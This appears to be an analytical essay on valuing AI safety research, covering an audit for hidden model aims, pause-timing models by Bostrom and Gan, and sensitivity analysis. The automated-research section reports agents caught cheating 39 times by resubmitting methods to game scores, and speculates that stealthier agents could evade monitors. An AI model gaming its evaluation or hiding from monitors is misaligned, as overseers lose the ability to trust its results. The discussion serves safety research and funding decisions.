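The staged research programme costs 0.044 on average. If the three decisions matter equally, the research is worth 0.088, twice its cost. If only the first matters, perhaps because that release can't be reversed, the research is worth 0.018 and the funder should turn it down. A single decision would justify the programme by itself if it were at least 3.6 years away. The first decision alone would also justify it if the team needed only about ten months on average.

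This calculation depends on the distribution of finishing times, not just the average. The exponential distribution implies that a successful team has a 28% chance of finishing within a year, which is too optimistic if the work has several required steps. If a successful team always took exactly three years, the audit would come too late for the first two decisions and the research would be worth 0.063. Experts who estimate q should therefore also estimate the chance of finishing by each decision date.

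The developer could instead hold the release until the audit was ready. In the earlier example, the audit was certain to be ready in a month, and waiting was worthwhile even though it lost 0.05. Here, the research would have less than a 3% chance of finishing in any given month, even if the developer knew it would eventually succeed. Waiting a month would gain about 0.006 in expectation. Waiting for one particular audit makes sense only when the team has nearly finished, but a delay also gives all other safety research more time, which could justify a longer wait.

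### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch a superintelligent system if safety research makes a catastrophe less likely each year. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die while waiting.

In his basic model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful launch extends this to 1,400 years through better medicine, and a failed one kills everyone. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and k for the rate at which safety research reduces the probability of failure. Expected years of life are highest if the launch takes place once that probability has fallen to

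(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

If it is already lower, the best time to launch is now. The table gives this threshold for different rates of progress, with Bostrom's waiting times for two levels of initial risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
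| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

When progress is very slow, waiting adds little safety while people continue to die of other causes, so it is usually better to launch immediately. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that further waiting removes little of it. Long delays are best at intermediate rates of progress, when each year removes enough risk to justify waiting but the work takes many years. The advice for slow progress depends heavily on the discount rate, however. With a 50% initial risk and 1% yearly progress, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years if people discount future years of life by 3% a year.

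The basic model assumes safety research proceeds at a constant rate. A second model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets the rate change once a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing at its design, and can use it in their work. Bostrom assumes that risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If such a system existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months at an initial risk of 5%, and 1.3 years at 20% or 50%. He therefore recommends moving quickly to a capable system and pausing briefly before deploying it.

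The recommended pauses end exactly when the assumed bursts of progress end, so their lengths provide no independent evidence. The argument for a late pause depends on whether access to the finished system speeds up safety research. Even if it does, a team that started developing the example's audit at the beginning of a 1.3-year pause would have only a 35% chance of finishing before the pause ended, assuming it would eventually succeed. A funder who expects a late pause should pay for the audit's development beforehand, so researchers can spend the pause adapting it to the real system.

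Bostrom also considers imperfect safety tests of a system whose initial risk is unknown. The tests shorten the average wait before launch from 6.3 to 4.2 years in one scenario, because good results justify launching earlier, and lengthen it from 1.3 to 3.2 years in another. They raise expected value in all eight scenarios, by at most 3.6%. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are weak and infrequent. He adds that the tests' value depends on whether decision-makers let the results change the launch date. The action probability a represents this condition in the running example.

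### Whose lives the model counts

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who are already alive. On this view, a launch with almost any risk below 97% is better than never launching, because otherwise everyone now alive eventually dies. The main objection is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Others point out that people alive today want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, and that counting only their own years of life ignores these wishes.

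Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, but is working out what it implies as one plausible component. He adds that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. Another commenter supports him by citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. This suggests that many people give future generations limited weight, but Bostrom gives them none in his calculation.

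This premise strongly affects the length of the delay. Under the earlier rule for minimising extinction risk, the harm from waiting is the background risk of extinction, which might be 0.1% a year, instead of a death rate of 2.5% a year. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 38 years instead of 9.4. The case for pausing late depends less on the premise, because it rests on when safety research is most productive.

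Bostrom warns that if a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that would help more. He adds that computing hardware could keep improving during the pause, which would make progress more abrupt when development resumed. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead on safety work, but he puts current leads at only a few months.

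### What an extra month is worth

An economist reaches the opposite conclusion about timing in some cases. As part of a study of legal ceilings on risk, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures a pause by how much it reduces the danger from AI, without counting deaths from other causes. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by approximately

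mA − w,

where m is the share of later hazard that the month's safety research removes, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from keeping the current model running during the month.

Gan's scenario covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, according to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A one-month pause at the start is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Later months are worth less because less danger lies ahead and the current model is riskier to keep running. After month 15.9, a pause at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good.

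Gan's basic scenario favours an early pause because it assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that all of its results carry over to stronger models. If productivity triples by the end of the period and half of the earlier knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Waiting until then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for starting at once. The tripling alone does not move the best date, and the loss of knowledge alone moves it only to month 2.1, with almost no benefit over starting at once. A funder choosing between early and late work on an audit therefore needs to know how much of what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to later ones. The evidence on audits is mixed, since some tools still work after small changes to a model but few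 researchers have tested the effect of larger changes.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that the value of an extra month first rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive. More productive research removes a larger share of the remaining danger each month, but it also leaves less danger to remove. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have 12 months before a dangerous system arrives and could get a thirteenth:

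| Share of remaining danger removed each month | Share of the original danger removed by the extra month |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 8% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 0.4% |

In Gan's full model, slowing down has negative value if safety research achieves nothing, because it only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. Past some level of productivity, more productive research makes extra time less valuable, and that level depends on the pace of development. If research becomes 10% more productive, the value of an extra month falls by 2% at the pace of racing laboratories and by 33% at the much slower pace they would choose together, because at the slower pace safety research has already removed more of the danger.

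Extra time and better research methods can therefore reinforce or replace each other. If safety research is weak, a better method makes a delay more valuable, and a funder has reason to support both. If it is already strong, a better method reduces the need for delay. Gan's calculations do not show which situation applies now, because they use illustrative inputs and nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard.

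### Automated alignment research

AI systems that do research could finish the audit sooner, but they could also bring forward the releases it is meant for. In the running example, only the ratio between the two speeds matters. The table assumes that the number of releases and the total cost of the research stay the same.

| What automation speeds up | Value with three decisions | Value with the first decision only |
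|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or both equally | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| Audit research, twofold | 0.132 | 0.031 |
| AI development, twofold | 0.052 | 0.010 |

If AI development sped up more than about 2.5 times as much as audit research, the three decisions together would no longer justify the programme's cost of 0.044.

An Anthropic study from August provides some evidence about the safety side. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models:

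- giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy)
- complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- lying under pressure (deception)
- making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

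Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a method and write a short paper on it. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and checked that general abilities had not declined significantly. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

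Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which exaggerates their ability. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

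The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers, so they could make this kind of work much cheaper. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With that data, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that score, which covered only the ten chosen failures.

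These projects produced fixes for problems that researchers could already measure. The audit in the running example is meant to detect hidden aims, which are much harder to score. Agents could improve an audit by testing it repeatedly on models with planted behaviour, but the improved audit might not work on misalignment that arises naturally. Chen and colleagues found that methods optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise. According to their summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research can be dangerous where people can't reliably judge the results, because errors go unnoticed. Monitors also caught the agents in the Anthropic study cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Agents that tried harder to avoid detection might have got away with more.

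Whether automation helps safeguards more than capabilities probably depends on how quickly researchers can check the results. An agent can try many ideas when each experiment takes half an hour, but serious failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each proposed solution would take much longer to test. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Gan reports that Amodei has argued that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Both could be right, since safety research could speed up and still fall further behind capability research.

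### How much time the forecasts leave

Forecasts of automated AI research suggest how soon the last useful decision might come. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, it takes 18 months to get from fully automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts. Gan cites published forecasts from the AI Futures Model by Lifland and colleagues, which have medians between 9 and 18 months for the same period. The forecasters also allow for much slower progress, with 90th percentiles ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

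Suppose that work on the audit starts at the beginning of this period, and that the only release decision it could improve comes at the end.

| Length of the period | Forecast | Value of the audit research |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Shortest median | 0.014 |
| 18 months | Longest median, and the worked example | 0.025 |
| 3.6 years | Lowest 90th percentile | 0.044 |
| 15.5 years | Highest 90th percentile | 0.063 |

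At any of the median forecasts, a programme that started this late would not be worth its cost of 0.044. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading developers could pause for roughly twelve months before a rival caught up. Using that whole year to delay the final decision would raise the value at 18 months from 0.025 to only 0.036. Starting the research two years before the period begins would help more, raising it to 0.043.

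Higher stakes could justify even a late start. If the loss L from releasing a misaligned model were 9 instead of 5, a working audit would add 0.45 to the value of the decision, and research with an 18-month deadline would be worth 0.053. These forecasts come from closely related work, so they probably understate how much experts disagree. They also cover only how long the period will last, so a funder still has to estimate when it will begin.

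## How far a ranking of research depends on the assumptions

A funder can accept the method and still doubt that its inputs are accurate enough to rank research projects. The success probability, the audit's error rates, the prior and the delivery date are rough estimates, and the audit research competes for funding with projects whose results are easier to predict.

Suppose that equally costly work on an existing safeguard would bring a guaranteed gain of 0.05. The audit research ranks narrowly ahead, with an expected gain of 0.063. (These numbers are all illustrative.) A working audit adds 0.21, so the ranking flips if the success probability q is below 0.05 / 0.21, or about 0.24. The evidence from recent auditing tests can't rule out a q that low.

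### Changing one input at a time

In a one-way sensitivity table, an analyst changes one input and leaves the others at their usual values. The last column below gives the break-even values. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Usual value | Range | Value of the audit research at each end | Audit research ranks first if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability q | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.021, 0.105 | above 0.24 |
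| Action probability a | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.032, 0.063 | above 0.79 |
| Detection rate d | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.033, 0.093 | above 0.51 |
| False-alarm rate f | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.090, 0.036 | below 0.15 |
| Loss L | 5 | 3 to 7 | 0.027, 0.099 | between 4.3 and 16 |
| Prior p | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.017, 0.009 | between 0.086 and 0.25 |

Every range includes a value that reverses the ranking, so the funder can't call the ranking robust. An analyst should also check values between the ends of a range, as the row for the prior shows. The existing safeguard ranks far ahead at both ends, but at a prior of one in six, where the audit's gain peaks, the audit research is worth 0.125.

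The table holds the gain from the existing safeguard at 0.05, which may be wrong when the two projects share an input. If the 0.05 comes from improving a filter so that it stops another 10% of misaligned models and no more sound ones, a smaller loss L would reduce the value of both projects, and the ranking would change at an L of about 3.4 instead of 4.3. Changing a shared input for only one project makes the ranking look more sensitive to that input than it is.

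### Inputs that multiply each other

One-way tables can also make a ranking look more robust than it is. The audit research still ranks first if only q falls to 0.26, with a value of 0.055, or if only the action probability a falls to 0.85, with a value of 0.054. But if both fall, its value is 0.26 × 0.85 × 0.21 = 0.046, and the existing safeguard ranks first. Because the calculation multiplies q by a, the same proportional error in both changes the value more than an error in either alone, so the analyst should vary them together. This two-way table varies both and uses bold type where the audit research ranks first.

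| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.75 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| q = 0.3 | 0.032 | 0.047 | **0.063** |
| q = 0.4 | 0.042 | **0.063** | **0.084** |
| q = 0.5 | **0.053** | **0.079** | **0.105** |

Multiplying average values is correct only if the inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.75, which put the audit research at 0.047, in second place. If the high values always occur together, the correct figure is 0.058 and the audit research ranks first. If a high q always comes with a low a, the figure is 0.037.

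The chance that researchers can build the audit and the chance that executives act on it could rise together or move in opposite directions. A clear definition of success might help researchers build the audit and help executives act on it, while a modest audit might be easier to build but less persuasive. The funder should therefore ask its experts how the inputs vary together as well as how large each one is.

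### The value of resolving one input

Sensitivity tables don't show how much a funder should spend to reduce its uncertainty. Straub and colleagues, in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend a measure that does. The information value of an input is

(average value of the best choice after learning the input) − (value of the best choice now).

If q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, a funder that learned its value before choosing would pick the existing safeguard at 0.1, for 0.05, and the audit research at 0.5, for 0.105. The average is 0.0775. Choosing without knowing q gives an average of 0.063, so learning q first is worth 0.0145.

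A pilot study of q should cost no more than that if its only use is to choose between these two projects. Stage one of the research programme costs 0.02, so it would be too expensive if it served only as a pilot, but it also advances the research.

A real pilot would be less informative. If it identified the right value of q four times in five, it would be worth 0.006. If it were right less than about 65% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even a discouraging result would leave the audit research ranked first.

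The funder can compare other inputs in the same way, again with illustrative numbers:

- If the detection rate d is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, learning it is worth 0.0085.
- If the false-alarm rate f is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, learning it is worth 0.007.
- If the loss L is equally likely to be 4.5 or 5.5, learning it is worth nothing. The audit research would be worth 0.054 or 0.072, and would rank first either way.

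Straub and colleagues warn that the values of learning each assumption separately can't be added to get the value of learning both. Learning both q and d is worth 0.0145, the same as learning q alone, because the audit research ranks higher at a q of 0.5 even with the lower detection rate, and ranks lower at a q of 0.1 even with the higher one. Learning both can also be worth more than the sum of the separate values. If q could be either 0.26 or 0.34 and d either 0.52 or 0.68, neither is worth learning by itself, but learning both is worth about 0.0015 because the ranking reverses when both are low.

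A ranking should also separate ignorance from chance, because a pilot can reveal how likely a project is to succeed but not whether it will. Knowing whether the audit research would succeed would be worth 0.035 to the funder, more than twice the value of learning q. In an example by Straub and colleagues, a planner chooses between three protection systems without knowing the greatest load they will face. Perfect foresight, including of that load, would be worth €2.3 million, while knowing everything that further study could reveal would be worth €0.92 million.

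The same example shows that the most useful study may be about an option that currently ranks lower. The planner prefers the middle system, which costs €15 million. Learning how strong the cheapest system is would be worth €459,000, more than learning anything about the middle one, because the cheapest system would be the better buy if it were strong enough. Learning the typical load would be slightly more likely to change the choice (37% versus 36%) but worth only €336,000. A funder should therefore not choose studies only by how likely they are to change its mind.

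### Two rankings from engineering practice

Straub and colleagues applied the measure to a possible flood basin on the Danube, using an unfinished model and a simplified decision. The basin had an expected net benefit of €6.8 million. The most valuable input to learn was the size of indirect damage, such as disruption, relative to direct damage. Learning it was worth €215,000, compared with about €200 for the error in the dike heights. When the team lowered the discount rate from 2% to 1%, the expected net benefit rose to €27.7 million and all the information values fell almost to zero. The uncertainty about damage was as large as before, but it could no longer plausibly change the decision.

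Their second case compared three Swiss sites for burying nuclear waste by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising strongly affected this probability at every site. But Nördlich Lägern had the lowest probability whatever the rate, and the information value of every input was zero.

The Swiss case is the best evidence that ranking can be useful even when the inputs are uncertain, but a ranking is this secure only if the uncertainty affects all the options alike. The ranking in the audit comparison is less secure because q affects only one of the two projects. The Swiss result also covers only the uncertainties that the analysts modelled.

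### Comparing information across decisions

A funder may also have to compare tests that serve different decisions, such as an audit for one developer and a cyber evaluation for another. Two common measures of a test's value are the increase in expected utility, where utility is a score that allows for attitudes to risk, and the buying price, which is the most the decision-maker would pay for the result. Hazen and Abbas prove in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* that the two measures are guaranteed to rank tests the same way across decisions only if the decision-maker is risk-neutral.

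In their example, two departments are equally averse to risk, and each could learn the outcome of a gamble before choosing whether to take it. The figures below are for a risk tolerance of $3,000 (a higher tolerance means less aversion).

| | First department | Second department |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gamble | Equal chances of winning or losing $1,000 | 90% chance of winning $2,000, 10% chance of losing $2,000 |
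| Utility gained from the information | 0.142 | 0.123 |
| Buying price | $459 | $623 |

The first department's information ranks above the second's by utility but below it by price. The second department is already likely to do well, and a risk-averse organisation gains less utility from an extra dollar when it already has more. The two rankings disagree for any risk tolerance between about $2,200 and $4,850.

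Hazen and Abbas recommend against comparing departments by expected utility gains when attitudes to risk matter. A third measure is the increase in the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the decision-maker values as highly as an uncertain prospect. This measure avoids the conflict if the organisation's aversion to risk doesn't change with its wealth. The increase then equals the buying price, and each department gets the same figure as headquarters would, provided its payoffs are independent of everyone else's.

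In *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information*, a University of Southern California article (Gruet, 2026), Abbas says most people use the utility measure, partly because it is easier to calculate. The proof doesn't show how often using it leads an organisation to choose the wrong test.

The figures in the running example assume risk neutrality, so the problem doesn't affect them. A funder that is especially averse to large losses should express the value of each developer's test as a price, using one shared attitude to risk. It should also check whether the payoffs are independent, since models from different developers could have the same flaw.

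### The case for a guarantee

All these methods use averages, and the strongest objection to averaging concerns decisions much larger than a research grant. A regulator that sets the pace of frontier AI may get only one chance, because a catastrophe would be irreversible. It also acts for people who disagree about the probabilities, and a company with a stake in the decision can shift the average by disputing a probability that nobody can check. A guarantee needs agreement only on a range of values. If it holds at the worst value, everyone who accepts the range can rely on it, however likely they think each value is.

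A plan built on a best estimate can also fail badly. In the study of risk ceilings discussed earlier, Gan examines a rule that slows AI development whenever the danger reaches a legal limit. If safety research is as productive as estimated, the rule delays development by 12 months, and a regulator could promise a delay of at most a year. The regulator would break that promise if research were half as productive, which would make the delay 25 months, or a quarter as productive, which would make it 52 months.

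In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its growing computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to ensure that every capability milestone arrives at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up. The regulator has to commit to a policy before it knows how productive safety research is.

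At the fitted productivity, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan fits this productivity to the 18-month example described earlier, in which the AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors limited each company's risk. Gan assumes that such limits would work like a 12-month pause at the start. The fitted productivity therefore rests on the AI Futures Project's judgement and Gan's modelling assumption rather than on a measurement.

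### The least productivity that any policy needs

The minimum follows from a short calculation. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. Research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, for a total of 17.2 months. Only 30 months are available, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. Productivity must then be at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57 of the fitted value. In general,

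minimum productivity = ln(h / c) / (g × T),

where h is the final model's hazard without protection, c is the ceiling, g is the fastest possible monthly fall in the logarithm of the hazard at the fitted productivity (0.236), and T is the time available in months.

Below this minimum, no policy makes it possible to keep both promises. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the work doesn't help, because the laboratory can't produce the necessary knowledge in time.

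The formula also shows how much the result depends on the regulator's choices. Halving the ceiling raises the minimum from 0.57 to 0.67. If a rival would catch up in six months instead of a year, the minimum is 0.72. With both changes, it is 0.84.

### Learning first, then replaying development

Meeting the minimum doesn't ensure success, because the laboratory also has to develop the models. Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the laboratory stops capability research for the first year and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, delayed by exactly one year.

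The second step takes a smaller share of the laboratory's computing power because that power doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year the laboratory has four times as much, so it can repeat the original path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half and use the rest for safety research.

Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. This threshold is higher than the simpler calculation's 0.57 mainly because that calculation leaves out the danger added by training stronger models. At 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% assumes the higher, fitted productivity, so the comparison slightly understates the improvement. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

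The 8% figure depends on following this particular policy. The ceiling alone gives little protection, because a hazard that stayed at the limit for all 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. Under the policy, customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a different version of the policy would reduce that loss to 4.1%.

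The result also requires that knowledge from early models help protect later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, the policy would need productivity above the fitted value.

A regulator could instead require minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers. That would fix the development dates but let the danger vary. In Gan's example, if safety research achieved nothing, the longer exposure to dangerous models would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

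### Limiting regret

Some people reject averages but find worst-case rules too pessimistic. They can use minimax regret, which compares each choice with what an informed person would have chosen and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the illustrative comparison of the two research projects:

| Project | Value if q = 0.1 | Value if q = 0.5 | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
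| Audit research | 0.021 | 0.105 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| Existing safeguard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.055 |

If a funder doesn't rank its options by average value, the ranking still depends on which rule it uses instead. A funder that wants the best worst-case value picks the existing safeguard, while one that wants to limit its regret picks the audit research.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to the decision of a regulator that must fix how a laboratory divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether danger continues after the period ends. The regulator must also limit the services that customers lose. Regret is the amount by which the probability of catastrophe exceeds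 what it would be under the best fixed division for the true case.

In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, regret is at most 0.28 percentage points, so the same division is close to the best whether research is strong or weak. Similarly, the same Swiss site was best at every rate of uplift.

The exception is spillover, where safety research also makes models more capable. The worst regret is then 5.90 points with the smallest of the three budgets for lost services, if customers can use the freed computing power as soon as development ends. Spillover makes capabilities arrive sooner, so customers lose less, and an informed regulator would use the savings for more safety research. Learning whether spillover exists would remove this regret, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

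A division with low regret can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If research has a quarter of its fitted productivity, the chosen division leaves a 97% chance of catastrophe, and no other fixed division within the budget does better. The comparison also excludes divisions that change over time. With known technology, spending more on safety early would lower the probability of catastrophe from 57.7% to 51.0%, a larger gain than removing the worst regret. Both of Gan's studies are working papers that use the same model and the same judgements, so neither independently confirms the other.

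Gan also tests whether extra safety computing should come from customers or from capability research. In the main scenario it should come from customers, whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 5% or 90%. This ranking reverses if capability research takes more than about 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use. People who strongly disagree about the danger could therefore still agree on the ranking if companies reported how much of their computing goes to capability research.

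### Who sets the bound

Worst-case rules also depend on numbers that someone must judge. Gan accepts that if safety research could be arbitrarily unproductive, no regulator could guarantee a ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard. The regulator must therefore first rule out low values for research productivity. A lower bound of 0.69 amounts to a claim that a month of ordinary safety research removes at least 5.8% of later danger. Accepting that claim without a measurement means making a probability judgement that lower values are too unlikely to plan for.

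Using minimax regret requires a similar judgement about which cases to include. In the comparison of research projects, it favours the audit only if the highest credible q is above about 0.38. If the funder ruled out q = 0.5 and capped the range at 0.3, the rule would favour the existing safeguard. Gan's worst regret likewise depends on including spillover among the 13 possibilities.

The threshold for q is 0.24 whether the research funder wants a guarantee or only a better average. The audit research is better on average if the mean of q is above 0.24, and it is better at every credible value of q only if q can't be below 0.24. Meeting the second standard takes more evidence, but both require an estimate of q.

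A single bound still has practical advantages for a regulator. Experts can argue about one published number instead of a whole distribution, and the effect of new evidence is easy to see. In Gan's scenario, evidence that raised the bound from 0.69 to 1 would cut the cost to customers from 13% to 4.1%. Measuring how much safety research reduces danger is therefore valuable even to people who reject expected values.

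The same standard works poorly for individual research grants. Any attempt to build a new safeguard may fail and gain nothing, so a funder that judged grants by their worst outcomes would always prefer to improve existing safeguards. It would never fund the research most likely to show that a stricter guarantee is possible. Expected value suits a funder that can spread its money over many projects and absorb the failures, while a regulator facing one irreversible decision has better reason to demand a bound.
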